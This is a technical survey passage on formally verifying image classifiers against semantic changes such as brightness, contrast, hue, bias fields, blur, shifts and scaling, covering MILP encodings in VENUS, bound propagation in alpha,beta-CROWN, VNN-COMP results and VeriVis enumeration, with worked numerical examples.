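Kouvaros and Lomuscio implemented the method in a tool called VENUS, which writes the constraints and passes them to the commercial solver Gurobi. When Gurobi branches on the binary variable of a ReLU, it fixes that unit as off in one branch and on in the other. The search ends when Gurobi finds a solution in which every binary variable is 0 or 1, which is a counterexample, or when it has established that no branch has a solution.

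A general solver has no information about the neural network behind the constraints, in which the state of one unit can determine the state of another. Botoeva and colleagues rebuilt VENUS in 2020 to use these dependencies. In their example, the input of unit A lies between −1 and 2 and that of unit B between −2 and 1. Unit C, in the next layer, receives A's output minus B's. A's output lies between 0 and 2 and B's between 0 and 1, so C's input lies between −1 and 2, and all three units are unstable. But if B is off, its output is 0 and C's input lies between 0 and 2, so C must be on.

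The combination "B off, C off" is therefore impossible. Under the 2018 convention, where δ = 1 means off, VENUS can exclude it with the constraint δ_B + δ_C ≤ 1, called a dependency cut. For n unstable units, one such cut removes a quarter of the 2ⁿ combinations.

Between consecutive layers, only a unit that is off can fix the state of a unit in the next layer. Switching a unit off sets its output to 0, which can tighten the next layer's bounds. Switching it on doesn't tighten them, because its output can still be anything from 0 to its upper bound. Within one layer, all four kinds of dependency between two units are possible. For example, if one unit's input is x and another's is x − 1, the second must be off whenever the first is. Botoeva and colleagues prove that dependencies across more than one layer are redundant, because every combination they exclude also violates a dependency between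 neighbouring layers.

VENUS looks for dependencies while the solver is running. By then the solver has fixed some of the units, which narrows the bounds on the rest and creates new dependencies. A cut found this way is valid only while those units stay in the same states, so it contains extra terms that switch it off elsewhere in the search.

The 2020 version also divides the range of the network's inputs into smaller pieces and writes a separate program for each, because more units are stable on a small piece. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method works badly for pictures with hundreds of independent pixels. With a transformation layer in front, the only free inputs are the transformation's parameters, and a photometric change has just two. Botoeva and colleagues measured speed-ups of at least ten times over competing tools. *The Second International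 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes a further branching method that uses the dependencies to divide a problem into subproblems that need fewer binary variables.

### Branch-and-bound without a general solver

According to *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), many verification algorithms are based on the mixed-integer formulation, but solving it directly is slow or intractable. The fastest current tools still branch on ReLUs, but they replace the linear program at each branch with linear bound propagation, which requires less computation.

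For example, for the unit with x between −2 and 3, we can show that 4 − y is always positive by replacing y with its upper bound 1.2 + 0.6x, which gives 4 − y ≥ 2.8 − 0.6x. The right-hand side is smallest at x = 3, where it equals 1, so 4 − y is always positive. In a deep network, x is a weighted sum of outputs from the preceding layer, so the verifier replaces those outputs with linear bounds too, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function is smallest over a box when each input is at one end of its range, and the sign of the input's coefficient determines which end. No step requires a linear-programming solver, and a graphics processor can do the calculation for many branches at once.

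The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. When a calculation needs a lower bound on y, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 is valid. The tool adjusts these slopes step by step to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β refers to a method that includes the current branch's on-or-off decisions in the same calculation. Each decision tightens the bounds, and once every unstable unit is fixed, the network is linear in that branch. The bounds at a single branch can be looser than those from a linear program, but the tool processes far more branches.

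The choice of what to split on also matters. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced a strategy for branching on ReLUs that works for convolutional networks and high-dimensional inputs, where earlier methods often failed.

Each approach still uses techniques from the other. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a mixed-integer program, with tight bounds from its own propagation as the constants. It also generates cuts, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) compares with those of Venus2, a later version of VENUS. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave their cuts to a MILP solver instead of their own faster one, and still outperformed Venus2. VENUS has moved towards bound propagation. In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante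 and colleagues describe a version that splits ReLUs and propagates bounds itself, and passes only the unresolved subproblems to Gurobi. They applied it to a Boeing network with around two million parameters that locates runway markings during landing. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* adapts VENUS again to handle camera movements.

### What complete verifiers can do in 2025 and 2026

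The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The problems are grouped into benchmarks of related problems, and the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

α,β-CROWN won the main track of VNN-COMP 2025 with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. VENUS was not among the ranked tools.

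*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points and solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 problems solved. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines bound propagation with several other techniques, including MILP solving.

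The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, give an idea of how much branching contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, attempts a proof by bound propagation without branching. It ran without a graphics processor and on only 17 of the 24 benchmarks, yet it found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below α,β-CROWN's 1,182. However, it produced only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

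People who propose benchmarks tend to choose problems that the tools have some chance of solving, so the high scores do not mean that complete verification has become easy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers trained to withstand pixel noise. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases remained undecided, including 14% of the cases for one network. These are mid-sized networks for small images, and their training was meant to make robustness provable.

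Researchers who need exact answers for smaller networks still use MILP. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, save time by verifying images together if the network processes them similarly. Their verifier analyses each image separately up to an intermediate layer, then builds one mixed-integer program for the group. If the proof fails, the verifier identifies the image that may not be robust and continues with the others. This method was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, but a complete verifier's running time still grows exponentially with the number of unstable units.

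Most of the image problems in these competitions involve pixel noise, and a transformation with one or two parameters can be much easier to verify. Kouvaros and colleagues ran VENUS on 20 runway images with a limit of three hours per image. It settled every case for brightness changes of up to 0.05, but ran out of time on 12 of the 20 for pixel noise of only 0.001.

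## Brightness, contrast and hue as constraints

Brightness and contrast are the easiest changes to write as constraints. A photometric change turns every pixel value p into μp + ν. Since the verifier works on one known image, p is a constant. A pixel with value 0.6 gives the equation x = 0.6μ + ν, which is linear in the unknowns μ and ν. Kouvaros and Lomuscio use one such equation per pixel, plus four inequalities that keep μ and ν within their ranges. An MNIST digit therefore needs 784 equations and no binary variables before the first layer of the classifier.

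If the image could vary as well, μp would be a product of two unknowns, which linear constraints cannot express. For this reason, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, had no direct way to combine pixel noise with contrast changes. They could combine noise with brightness changes, because p + ν stays linear when p varies. A similar product appears when a verifier combines a colour change with a shift. Two photometric changes in a row don't cause this problem, because applying μ₁ and ν₁ and then μ₂ and ν₂ is equivalent to a single change, μ₂μ₁p + μ₂ν₁ + ν₂.

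Some everyday effects change μ and ν together. A contrast control often keeps a middle grey g fixed and scales every other value's distance from it by c, so a pixel value p becomes g + c(p − g). This is the photometric change with μ = c and ν = (1 − c)g. Uniform haze of density ε mixes every pixel with the haze colour C, so p becomes (1 − ε)p + εC. For white haze on a greyscale picture, C is 1, so μ = 1 − ε and ν = ε. Coloured haze needs a separate ν for each colour channel.

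In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) verified two small classifiers of speed-limit signs against haze, with the haze density ε as the only unknown. On one of the signs, pixel noise of 0.002 was enough to change the first classifier's label, while the second withstood noise up to 0.006. But the first withstood haze up to a density of 0.623 and the second only up to 0.525, so robustness to noise did not predict which was more robust to haze. Paterson and colleagues tested contrast changes but did not verify them. Their contrast formula for a pixel value p, (p − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), is not linear in ε, but substituting k = 1/(1 − ε) gives 0.5 + k(p − 0.5), which is linear in k, so a verifier could have handled it too.

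### Two safe ranges can make an unsafe one

Take a picture with two pixels, 0.2 and 0.6, and a classifier with a single unit h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Class A always scores 0.3 and class B scores h. The original pixels add up to 0.8, so h is 0 and the label is A. For contrast factors from 1 to 1.5 and brightness changes from 0 to 0.2, the search for a counterexample has these constraints:

- 1 ≤ μ ≤ 1.5 and 0 ≤ ν ≤ 0.2
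- x₁ = 0.2μ + ν and x₂ = 0.6μ + ν
- w = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ w, h ≤ w + 0.2δ and h ≤ 0.6(1 − δ)
- h ≥ 0.3

The only binary variable, δ, belongs to the classifier's own ReLU. Its constants are 0.2 and 0.6 because w lies between −0.2 and 0.6.

If only the brightness changes, μ = 1 and w = 2ν − 0.2, which is at most 0.2. Since h cannot reach 0.3, the program has no solution and the label does not change. If only the contrast changes, ν = 0 and w = 0.8μ − 1, which is also at most 0.2, so the label again stays the same. But if both change, with μ = 1.5 and ν = 0.2, the pixels become 0.5 and 1.1, h is 0.6 and the label changes to B.

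Either change alone raises the sum of the pixels by up to 0.4. The first 0.2 only brings w up to 0, where the unit switches on, so the score of class B rises by at most 0.2. Both changes together raise the sum by up to 0.8. Only the first 0.2 is again needed to bring w up to 0, so the score rises by up to 0.6.

The two separate certificates cover only two edges of the rectangle of parameter values. The label changes wherever 0.8μ + 2ν exceeds 1.3, a triangle in one corner that makes up 28% of the rectangle's area. A user who expects brightness and contrast to change together, as they do when the weather changes, therefore needs a certificate for the joint range.

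The joint range can be any set that linear constraints can describe, not only a rectangle. Adding the constraint 2(μ − 1) + 5ν ≤ 1 reduces the rectangle to a triangle, which allows the full contrast change, the full brightness change or a proportional mixture of the two. In this triangle 0.8μ + 2ν is at most 1.2, so h is at most 0.2 and the classifier is robust. Robustness on the triangle has to be proved separately, because another network could be robust to each change alone and fail on a mixture.

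### Clipping to the valid pixel range

The brightened picture above has a pixel value of 1.1, which is outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Image software would clip it to 1. The sum would then be 1.5 and h would be 0.5, so in this case the label would still change.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2018 constraints omit clipping, because they introduce a symbol for the largest pixel value but never use it in a constraint. Their encoding is exact for the formula μp + ν, but for real brightened pictures it can report violations that don't exist and miss ones that do. For example, if class A scored 0.55 instead of 0.3, the program would report a spurious counterexample with h = 0.6, although no clipped picture in the range gets h above 0.5.

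The opposite error is worse, because it produces a false certificate. Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel picture "edge" if the second pixel exceeds the first by more than 0.2, and the pixels are 0.2 and 0.6. Without clipping, no brightness change affects the difference between them, so the verifier certifies every range. With clipping, ν = 0.7 gives 0.9 and 1, which differ by 0.1, so the label changes. Clipping matters for almost every change to an MNIST digit, because the background is black and the middle of a stroke is close to white.

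Mohapatra and colleagues include clipping in their tool, Semantify-NN, by writing it as a difference of two ReLUs:

clip(y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 1).

For y = −0.2 both terms are 0, for y = 0.5 the result is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and for y = 1.1 it is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. A MILP can then encode clipping as one more ReLU layer, with the same four constraints per unit.

This layer needs binary variables only for pixels whose values can fall below 0 or exceed 1. In the example, the first pixel stays between 0.2 and 0.5, so clipping never affects it. The second lies between 0.6 and 1.1, so it can exceed 1 but not fall below 0, and it needs one binary variable. A pixel needs two only if its value can both fall below 0 and exceed 1.

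A digit can still need hundreds of binary variables, but most combinations of their values are impossible. As long as μ is positive, a photometric change never reverses the order of two pixel values, so the brightest pixels always reach the upper limit first. If a picture has 256 different pixel values, there are at most 257 possible sets of pixels that exceed 1. Constraints like the dependency cuts in VENUS can rule out the other combinations.

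### Turning the hue of a pixel

Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red. Mohapatra and colleagues measure it from 0 to 6, so one unit is 60°. A hue change adds the same ε to the hue of every pixel.

For one pixel, let m be the smallest of its three colour values and d the difference between the largest and the smallest. Turning the hue changes neither. If h is the original hue and h′ = h + ε the new one, the new red value is

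m + d·φ(h′),

where φ depends only on the hue. It is 1 from 0 to 1, falls steadily to 0 between 1 and 2, stays at 0 until 4, rises back to 1 between 4 and 5, and stays there until 6. A sum of ReLUs with one term for each bend produces exactly this shape:

φ(h′) = 1 − ReLU(h′ − 1) + ReLU(h′ − 2) + ReLU(h′ − 4) − ReLU(h′ − 5).

At h′ = 3, for example, this gives 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 0. Green and blue follow the same curve, shifted along the wheel by 2 and 4 units. The formula holds for hues from 0 to 6, so a pixel whose hue passes 6 and wraps around to red needs extra terms.

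Consider an orange pixel with red 0.9, green 0.5 and blue 0.1. Here m = 0.1, d = 0.8 and h = 0.5. Let ε range from 0 to 1, so that h′ goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The last three ReLUs in the formula are always off in this range, which leaves

red = 0.9 − 0.8y, with y = ReLU(ε − 0.5).

The input of this ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the constraints for the MILP are

- 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1
- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ ε − 0.5
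- y ≤ ε − 0.5 + 0.5δ and y ≤ 0.5(1 − δ)
- red = 0.9 − 0.8y

The green value is 0.5 + 0.8ε − 0.8y, which uses the same y, and blue stays at 0.1, so one binary variable is enough for all three channels. At ε = 0.5 the pixel is yellow (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), and at ε = 1 it is yellowish green (0.5, 0.9, 0.1).

The bends are all at whole-number hues, so a range of up to 60° needs at most one binary variable per pixel, or 1,024 for a 32 × 32 colour picture.

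### Saturation and lightness

Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey. The pixel's lightness l is the midpoint between its largest and smallest colour values, and a saturation change moves every channel towards l or away from it. If s is the original saturation, the new red value is

l + ((red − l)/s) × clip(s + ε).

Everything in this formula except ε is a known number, so only the two ReLUs for clipping are nonlinear. The orange pixel has l = 0.5 and s = 0.8, so its red value is 0.5 + 0.5 × clip(0.8 + ε). At ε = −0.8 all three channels are 0.5 and the pixel is grey.

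Lightness is slightly more complicated, because colours fade as they approach black or white. If l′ is the new lightness after clipping, the new red value is l′ plus a constant times 1 − |2l′ − 1|. This last factor is 0 for black and white and 1 halfway between them. In terms of ReLUs it is

ReLU(2l′) − 2ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2).

The ReLU formula in the paper by Mohapatra and colleagues has a misprint. It gives one minus the intended value, so black would get the factor 1.

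### What the colour layers gain

Mohapatra and colleagues put these layers in front of the classifier and ran verifiers that propagate linear bounds instead of a MILP solver. For the comparison with pixel noise, they used two noise balls, one with a single radius for all pixels and one with a separate radius for each.

The table shows the largest changes they could certify for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The values are averages over 200 test images. For each image they chose one other class at random and certified only that the network would not switch to that class, which is easier than ruling out every other class. The last column gives the average size of the smallest change for which a grid search found a failure.

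| Change | Noise ball, one radius | Noise ball, radius per pixel | Colour layer | Colour layer, range split | Failure found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (unit: 60°) | 0.0067 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Saturation | 0.0035 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.0010 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

For hue, the certified change grew from 0.4° with the simple noise ball to 24° with the colour layer and 108° with splitting. The grid search found failures at 118° on average, so the certificate can't improve much further. Across all the networks tested, the colour layer alone certified changes 40 to 110 times as large as the simple noise ball did. Most of these factors fall short of the 100 to 1,000 given in the paper's introduction. Splitting raised the factor to as much as 570.

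A colour layer helps only if the verifier tracks how the pixels change together. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) proves that interval arithmetic gives the same output bounds for brightness changes of up to λ as for pixel noise of radius λ. Symbolic bounds and a MILP both preserve the dependence between pixels, because the same variable ν appears in every pixel's expression.

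### Why splitting the range helps

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier certifies a set of images with a single set of linear bounds, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. This is why it helps to split the range of a hue change and verify each part separately, as VENUS does with a network's inputs. For unclipped photometric changes, the verifier has no extra images to certify as long as the range of μ and ν is a rectangle or another convex shape, because every weighted average of images in the range is then also in the range.

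A hue change need not move a pixel in a straight line. The orange pixel above goes from (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) through the bright yellow (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), whereas the average of its two endpoints is a dull yellow, (0.7, 0.7, 0.1). A verifier with a single set of bounds must also prove that the dull yellow is safe, and it fails if the classifier misclassifies that image. If we split the range at ε = 0.5, this pixel moves in a straight line in each half, and the dull yellow is no longer included. A MILP excludes it without splitting, because the binary variable already separates the two halves.

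For colour changes with one parameter, Mohapatra and colleagues found that dividing the range into a few parts was enough. The time grows in proportion to the number of parts, so varying several parameters together takes longer. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example with three parameters: rotations of up to 2°, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. It reports that dividing each range into four parts produces 64 verification problems per image, and dividing each into ten produces 1,000.

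### Lighting that μ and ν cannot express

A single μ and ν apply the same change to every pixel, but real light often falls unevenly. A lamp at one side brightens half of a picture, and many lenses darken the corners. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020) describe smooth variations in brightness, called bias fields, as also widespread in chest X-rays and attribute them to faulty image acquisition.

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* extends the method to such variations by making the contrast factor depend on the pixel's position. Along a row of n pixels, a first-order field multiplies pixel i by a₀ + a₁(i/n). A pixel of value 0.6 in the middle of the row becomes 0.6a₀ + 0.3a₁, which is linear in the unknown coefficients. With a₀ = 1 and a₁ = −0.5, the left end of the row hardly changes, the middle pixel falls to 0.45 and the right end loses half its brightness.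 Higher-order fields add terms in (i/n)², (i/n)³ and so on, and a field over a whole image uses products of such terms for rows and columns. Henriksen and Lomuscio also allow a second field that is added to the pixels. Ordinary contrast and brightness changes are the order-zero cases of the multiplied and added fields, respectively.

The positions and pixel values are known, so the field becomes one linear layer with the coefficients as its inputs. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that a verifier with this layer could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs. One benchmark in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) uses the same encoding for a CIFAR-10 classifier. This encoding has 16 inputs, compared with 3,072 for pixel noise on the same images, and each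 coefficient can vary by 0.06.

A certificate for this range covers much stronger lighting changes in one corner of the picture than in the opposite corner. In Henriksen and Lomuscio's definition, a third-order field has 16 coefficients, and i/n and its counterpart for columns run from almost 0 to 1. Where both are close to 0, nearly all the terms vanish, so the brightness can change by about 6%. Where both are 1, all 16 terms count fully and their changes can add up to 96%.

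Smooth fields cannot reproduce a shadow with a sharp edge, but if the shadow's outline is known, scaling the pixels inside it by one factor is again a linear constraint. Coloured light is also easy to add by replacing the single μ, which scales all channels equally, with one factor per channel. Evening sun, for example, strengthens red more than blue.

Gamma correction, which replaces p by pʳ, is harder to encode. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) lists it as a separate photometric transformation next to brightness and contrast. With r = 0.5, the pixel values 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. No μ and ν can produce all three results, because the values that fit the first two pixels would turn the third into about 1.06. For a fixed pixel, pʳ is a curve in the unknown r, which a MILP can only enclose between straight lines, so the encoding is no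 longer exact.

No formula for the pixels can recover detail lost to overexposure. If a bright sky has the value 1 everywhere, μ = 0.8 turns it into a uniform 0.8. A real photograph taken with a shorter exposure might show clouds, but the original picture contains no information about them.

### Blur and camera shake

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so blur is also linear once the image is known. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use a kernel that changes gradually from "no effect" to full blur as a strength z goes from 0 to 1. For camera shake along a diagonal, their 3 × 3 kernel has the weight 1 − 2z/3 in the centre and z/3 in two opposite corners, with 0 everywhere else. The weights always add up to 1, which preserves the overall brightness. If the centre pixel is 0.9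 and the two corner pixels are 0.3, the new value is

0.9(1 − 2z/3) + 0.3(z/3) + 0.3(z/3) = 0.9 − 0.4z.

At full strength this is 0.5, the average of the three pixels. The verifier finds these expressions for a whole picture by applying two fixed kernels, one for the constant parts and one for the coefficients of z. The results become the biases and weights of a linear layer whose only input is z.

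An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed let each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood. This covers every kernel with non-negative weights that add up to 1, but it treats the pixels as independent. Brückner and Lomuscio's reimplementation could not certify any image on any of their four benchmarks, even with 3 × 3 neighbourhoods.

Their own encoding settled every case for ResNet18, a network with 11.7 million parameters, on 50 CIFAR-10 images. With a 3 × 3 box blur, which averages all nine pixels, the network was robust for 32 images over the full range of strengths. With a 9 × 9 box blur it was robust for only 10, but with 9 × 9 sharpening it was robust for 40. Robustness to camera shake depended on the direction of the shake. On 45 problems with MNIST digits and 9 × 9 kernels, the networks were robust to full-strength shake at 90° in 36 cases and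 at 135° in only 13.

The strength z controls how much of the fully blurred image is mixed into the sharp one, not how far the camera moves. At z = 0.5 the layer averages the two images, whereas a shorter camera movement would leave a shorter streak. Varying z for a 9 × 9 kernel therefore doesn't produce the 5 × 5 blur, which needs a separate certificate.

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, a 2025 preprint, applies the same idea to filters and distortions in images, audio and health data. It too controls the whole effect with a single strength variable. Giving each kernel weight its own variable would cover more kinds of blur, but the weights might then not add up to 1, and the verifier could return counterexamples that no real blur produces. Existing verifiers solved 78% of the preprint's 5,508 problems within a minute each.

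## Shifts and rescaling by whole pixels

A shift by whole pixels moves pixel values without changing them, unlike a colour change. The verifier works on one known picture, so it can compute every shifted copy in advance, and the solver only has to choose among them. Kouvaros and Lomuscio encode this choice with one binary variable per candidate shift.

### Choosing one shift from a list

Take a picture that is a single row of three pixels, (0, 1, 0.4), and let the shift t be −1, 0 or 1. The binary variables δ₋₁, δ₀ and δ₁ stand for the three candidates, and two equations control them:

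- δ₋₁ + δ₀ + δ₁ = 1
- t = −δ₋₁ + δ₁

The first forces the solver to choose exactly one shift, and the second turns the choice into a number. The output pixel at position u comes from position u + t of the original, so each output pixel is a sum of candidate source pixels times binary variables:

- y₁ = ?·δ₋₁ + 0·δ₀ + 1·δ₁
- y₂ = 0·δ₋₁ + 1·δ₀ + 0.4·δ₁
- y₃ = 1·δ₋₁ + 0.4·δ₀ + ?·δ₁

For example, if δ₁ = 1, the middle pixel is 0.4 and the picture has moved one place to the left. With the affine matrix, a positive shift moves points to the right, so anyone reading a counterexample from this program has to reverse the sign. The source pixels are known numbers, so the equations are linear and exact and need no big-M constant.

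The question marks stand for positions 0 and 4, which do not exist. The formula in the 2018 paper refers to such positions without giving a padding rule for them. Software commonly uses one of these:

| Padding rule | Result for t = −1 | Result for t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with black | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| Repeat the edge pixel | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.4, 0.4) |
| Wrap around | (0.4, 0, 1) | (1, 0.4, 0) |

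Each rule replaces the question marks with known numbers, so the program stays the same size. But the rules don't always produce the same picture, which can change whether the classifier is robust. All three produce the same picture for small shifts of a digit with a wide black border, but usually not for shifts of a photograph.

In two dimensions, shifts of up to k pixels in each direction need (2k + 1)² binary variables, which is 9 for k = 1 and 361 for k = 9.

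### Shrinking and enlarging

Kouvaros and Lomuscio encode scaling the same way, with one binary variable for each whole-number factor d. Subsampling by d replaces each d × d block with the mean of its pixels. For the row (0, 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4), a factor of 2 gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and a factor of 3 gives (0.4, 0.6). If d can be 2 or 3, the first two output pixels are

- y₁ = 0.5δ₂ + 0.4δ₃
- y₂ = 0.4δ₂ + 0.6δ₃

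The means are known numbers too, so these equations are also linear. (The printed formula starts each block one pixel too early, which looks like a misprint.) A shrunken picture doesn't fill the network's input. At d = 2, an MNIST digit covers only 14 × 14 of the 28 × 28 positions, and the paper again has no rule for the rest.

Zooming copies each pixel into a d × d block, so output position u takes its value from position u/d, rounded up. The same row becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) for d = 2 and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) for d = 3, and the third output pixel is 1·δ₂ + 0·δ₃. Zooming needs no padding, but it enlarges the top left corner instead of the centre. At d = 7, all 28 output rows come from the first four rows of the original. An image with four blank rows at the top therefore becomes completely black, and a change of label there doesn't show how the classifier handles larger digits.

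Neither encoding can represent a scaling factor of 1.1, which a slightly closer camera might produce, because it would move pixels to fractional positions.

### Adding a contrast change

Suppose the contrast of the three-pixel row can also change, by a factor μ between 0.8 and 1.2. After the shift and the contrast change, the middle pixel is μδ₀ + 0.4μδ₁, which contains products of unknowns. Linear constraints can express these products exactly, because one factor is binary and the other is bounded. For μ between L and U, a new variable w equals μδ if and only if

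- w ≥ Lδ
- w ≤ Uδ
- w ≥ μ − U(1 − δ)
- w ≤ μ − L(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first two constraints force w to be 0, and the last two have no effect because μ lies between L and U. If δ = 1, the last two force w to equal μ.

The order of the layers affects how many such products the program needs. If the colour layer comes first, its output for each pixel is an unknown, and the shift layer multiplies these unknowns by the binary variables. For an MNIST digit, this gives up to 7,056 products (784 pixels × 9 shifts). If the shift layer comes first, its input is the known picture, and the only products are the nine μδ, one for each shift, which all the pixels share. The two orders give the same picture except at the border, where brightening affects the black pixels that fill the gap only if the shift comes first.

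Even fewer constraints are enough because exactly one shift applies. The nine products must add up to μ, and each must lie between Lδ and Uδ for its own δ.

For example, a classifier might label the image "B" if its first two pixels add up to more than 1.5, and "A" otherwise. With black padding, their sum is 0, 1 or 1.4 for the three shifts, and a contrast change alone raises it to at most 1.2, so neither change alone moves the label from "A". Applying both gives a sum of μδ₀ + 1.4μδ₁, which is 1.68 when δ₁ = 1 and μ = 1.2, so the label changes to "B". As with brightness and contrast, certifying each change separately doesn't certify the combination.

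### Several transformations in a row

Kouvaros and Lomuscio state that their theorem holds for any finite composition of the transformations in the paper. In their formulas, each transformation multiplies its input pixels by its own unknowns. These pixels are known numbers only for the first transformation, so later ones multiply unknowns by unknowns, and they do not explain how to handle these products.

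This is easy to fix for shifts and scalings, since their unknowns are binary and the four inequalities above apply. A second photometric change is harder because it multiplies the output of the first by μ₂, which gives the terms μ₂μ₁ and μ₂ν₁, each a product of two continuous unknowns. No finite set of linear constraints can describe such a product exactly, even with binary variables, because the constraints produce flat pieces and the product's graph is a curved surface.

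The way out is the merger from the section on colour changes, with each product as a single unknown. With m for μ₂μ₁ and s for μ₂ν₁, a pixel p becomes mp + s + ν₂. If μ₁ can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and ν₁ from 0 to 0.1, the new unknowns must satisfy

- 0.9μ₂ ≤ m ≤ 1.1μ₂
- 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.1μ₂

These constraints are linear, and they are exact as long as μ₂ is positive, because any solution then yields values μ₁ = m/μ₂ and ν₁ = s/μ₂ that lie within their ranges. So the theorem extends to two photometric changes in a row, but only after a rewriting that the paper doesn't mention. If the software clips the pixels between the two changes, they can no longer be merged this way.

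Successive shifts don't combine as easily. Moving (0, 1, 0.4) one place to the right and then back, with black padding, gives (0, 1, 0), because the first shift moves the last pixel out of the picture. A program for two successive shifts therefore has to keep both. Interpolation causes a similar problem inside the picture. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that two successive interpolated rotations generally differ from a single rotation by the total angle.

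### Why not just run the network on every shift?

Shifting an image by whole pixels within a given range produces a finite number of images. For k = 1 there are nine, so a user can run the network on each and compare the labels. This procedure is sound and complete. It needs no big-M constants, works for any type of network and uses the same padding as the real software.

Mohapatra and colleagues handle shifts this way, although they built special layers for colour changes. Their enumeration took between 0.39 and 1.36 seconds on average, depending on the network. They warn that the number of pictures grows combinatorially when several discrete transformations are combined.

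VENUS did far worse on the smallest range, shifts of up to one pixel. It settled only 5 of 100 MNIST images within the limit of 200 seconds per image, and those five took 48 seconds on average. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because the paper's construction also includes the pixel-noise layer for fractional shifts. With noise, the program covers infinitely many images around each of the nine shifted images, and the paper doesn't state how much noise the tests allowed.

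Even without noise, a MILP solver can waste time on this problem. When it relaxes the binary variables, it allows mixtures of shifted pictures. For example, with δ₋₁ = δ₁ = 0.5 and black padding, the three-pixel row becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.5), which no shift produces. Fixing the shift would remove all the mixtures and determine the state of every ReLU, so a solver that branched on the shift first would finish after nine easy cases. But the program also contains hundreds of binary variables for the network, and a general solver may branch on those first.

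### VeriVis and its lists of critical values

VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, extends enumeration to transformations with continuous parameters. Pixels in a stored picture have whole-number positions and whole-number values from 0 to 255, so many parameter values produce the same picture after rounding. It is enough to test one parameter value from each group that produces the same picture. Pei and colleagues call the values to test "critical". Any parameter value between two neighbouring critical values produces the same picture as one of the two.

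The critical values for brightness are the 511 whole numbers from −255 to 255. Those for shifts are the whole-pixel shifts, because VeriVis rounds the new positions to the nearest pixel.

Rotations take more work. Consider a pixel 100 places to the right of the picture's centre. As the picture turns by an angle θ, this pixel moves up by 100 sin θ places, and its rounded height changes when this reaches 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on. These changes happen at about 0.29°, 0.86°, 1.43° and just over 2°, so the pixel has only four different positions within the first 2°. A pixel 10 places from the centre doesn't move until about 2.9°. VeriVis collects these angles for all pixels and tests the resulting list. The list grows at most with the square of the number of pixels for rotations and with the cube for shears.

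The table shows how many critical values Pei and colleagues counted for 224 × 224 pixel images, and how long it took to check them all for one image with the VGG-19 classifier.

| Transformation | Range | Critical values | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 5 |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 9 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 715 |
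| Scaling | factor 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,799 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,864 |

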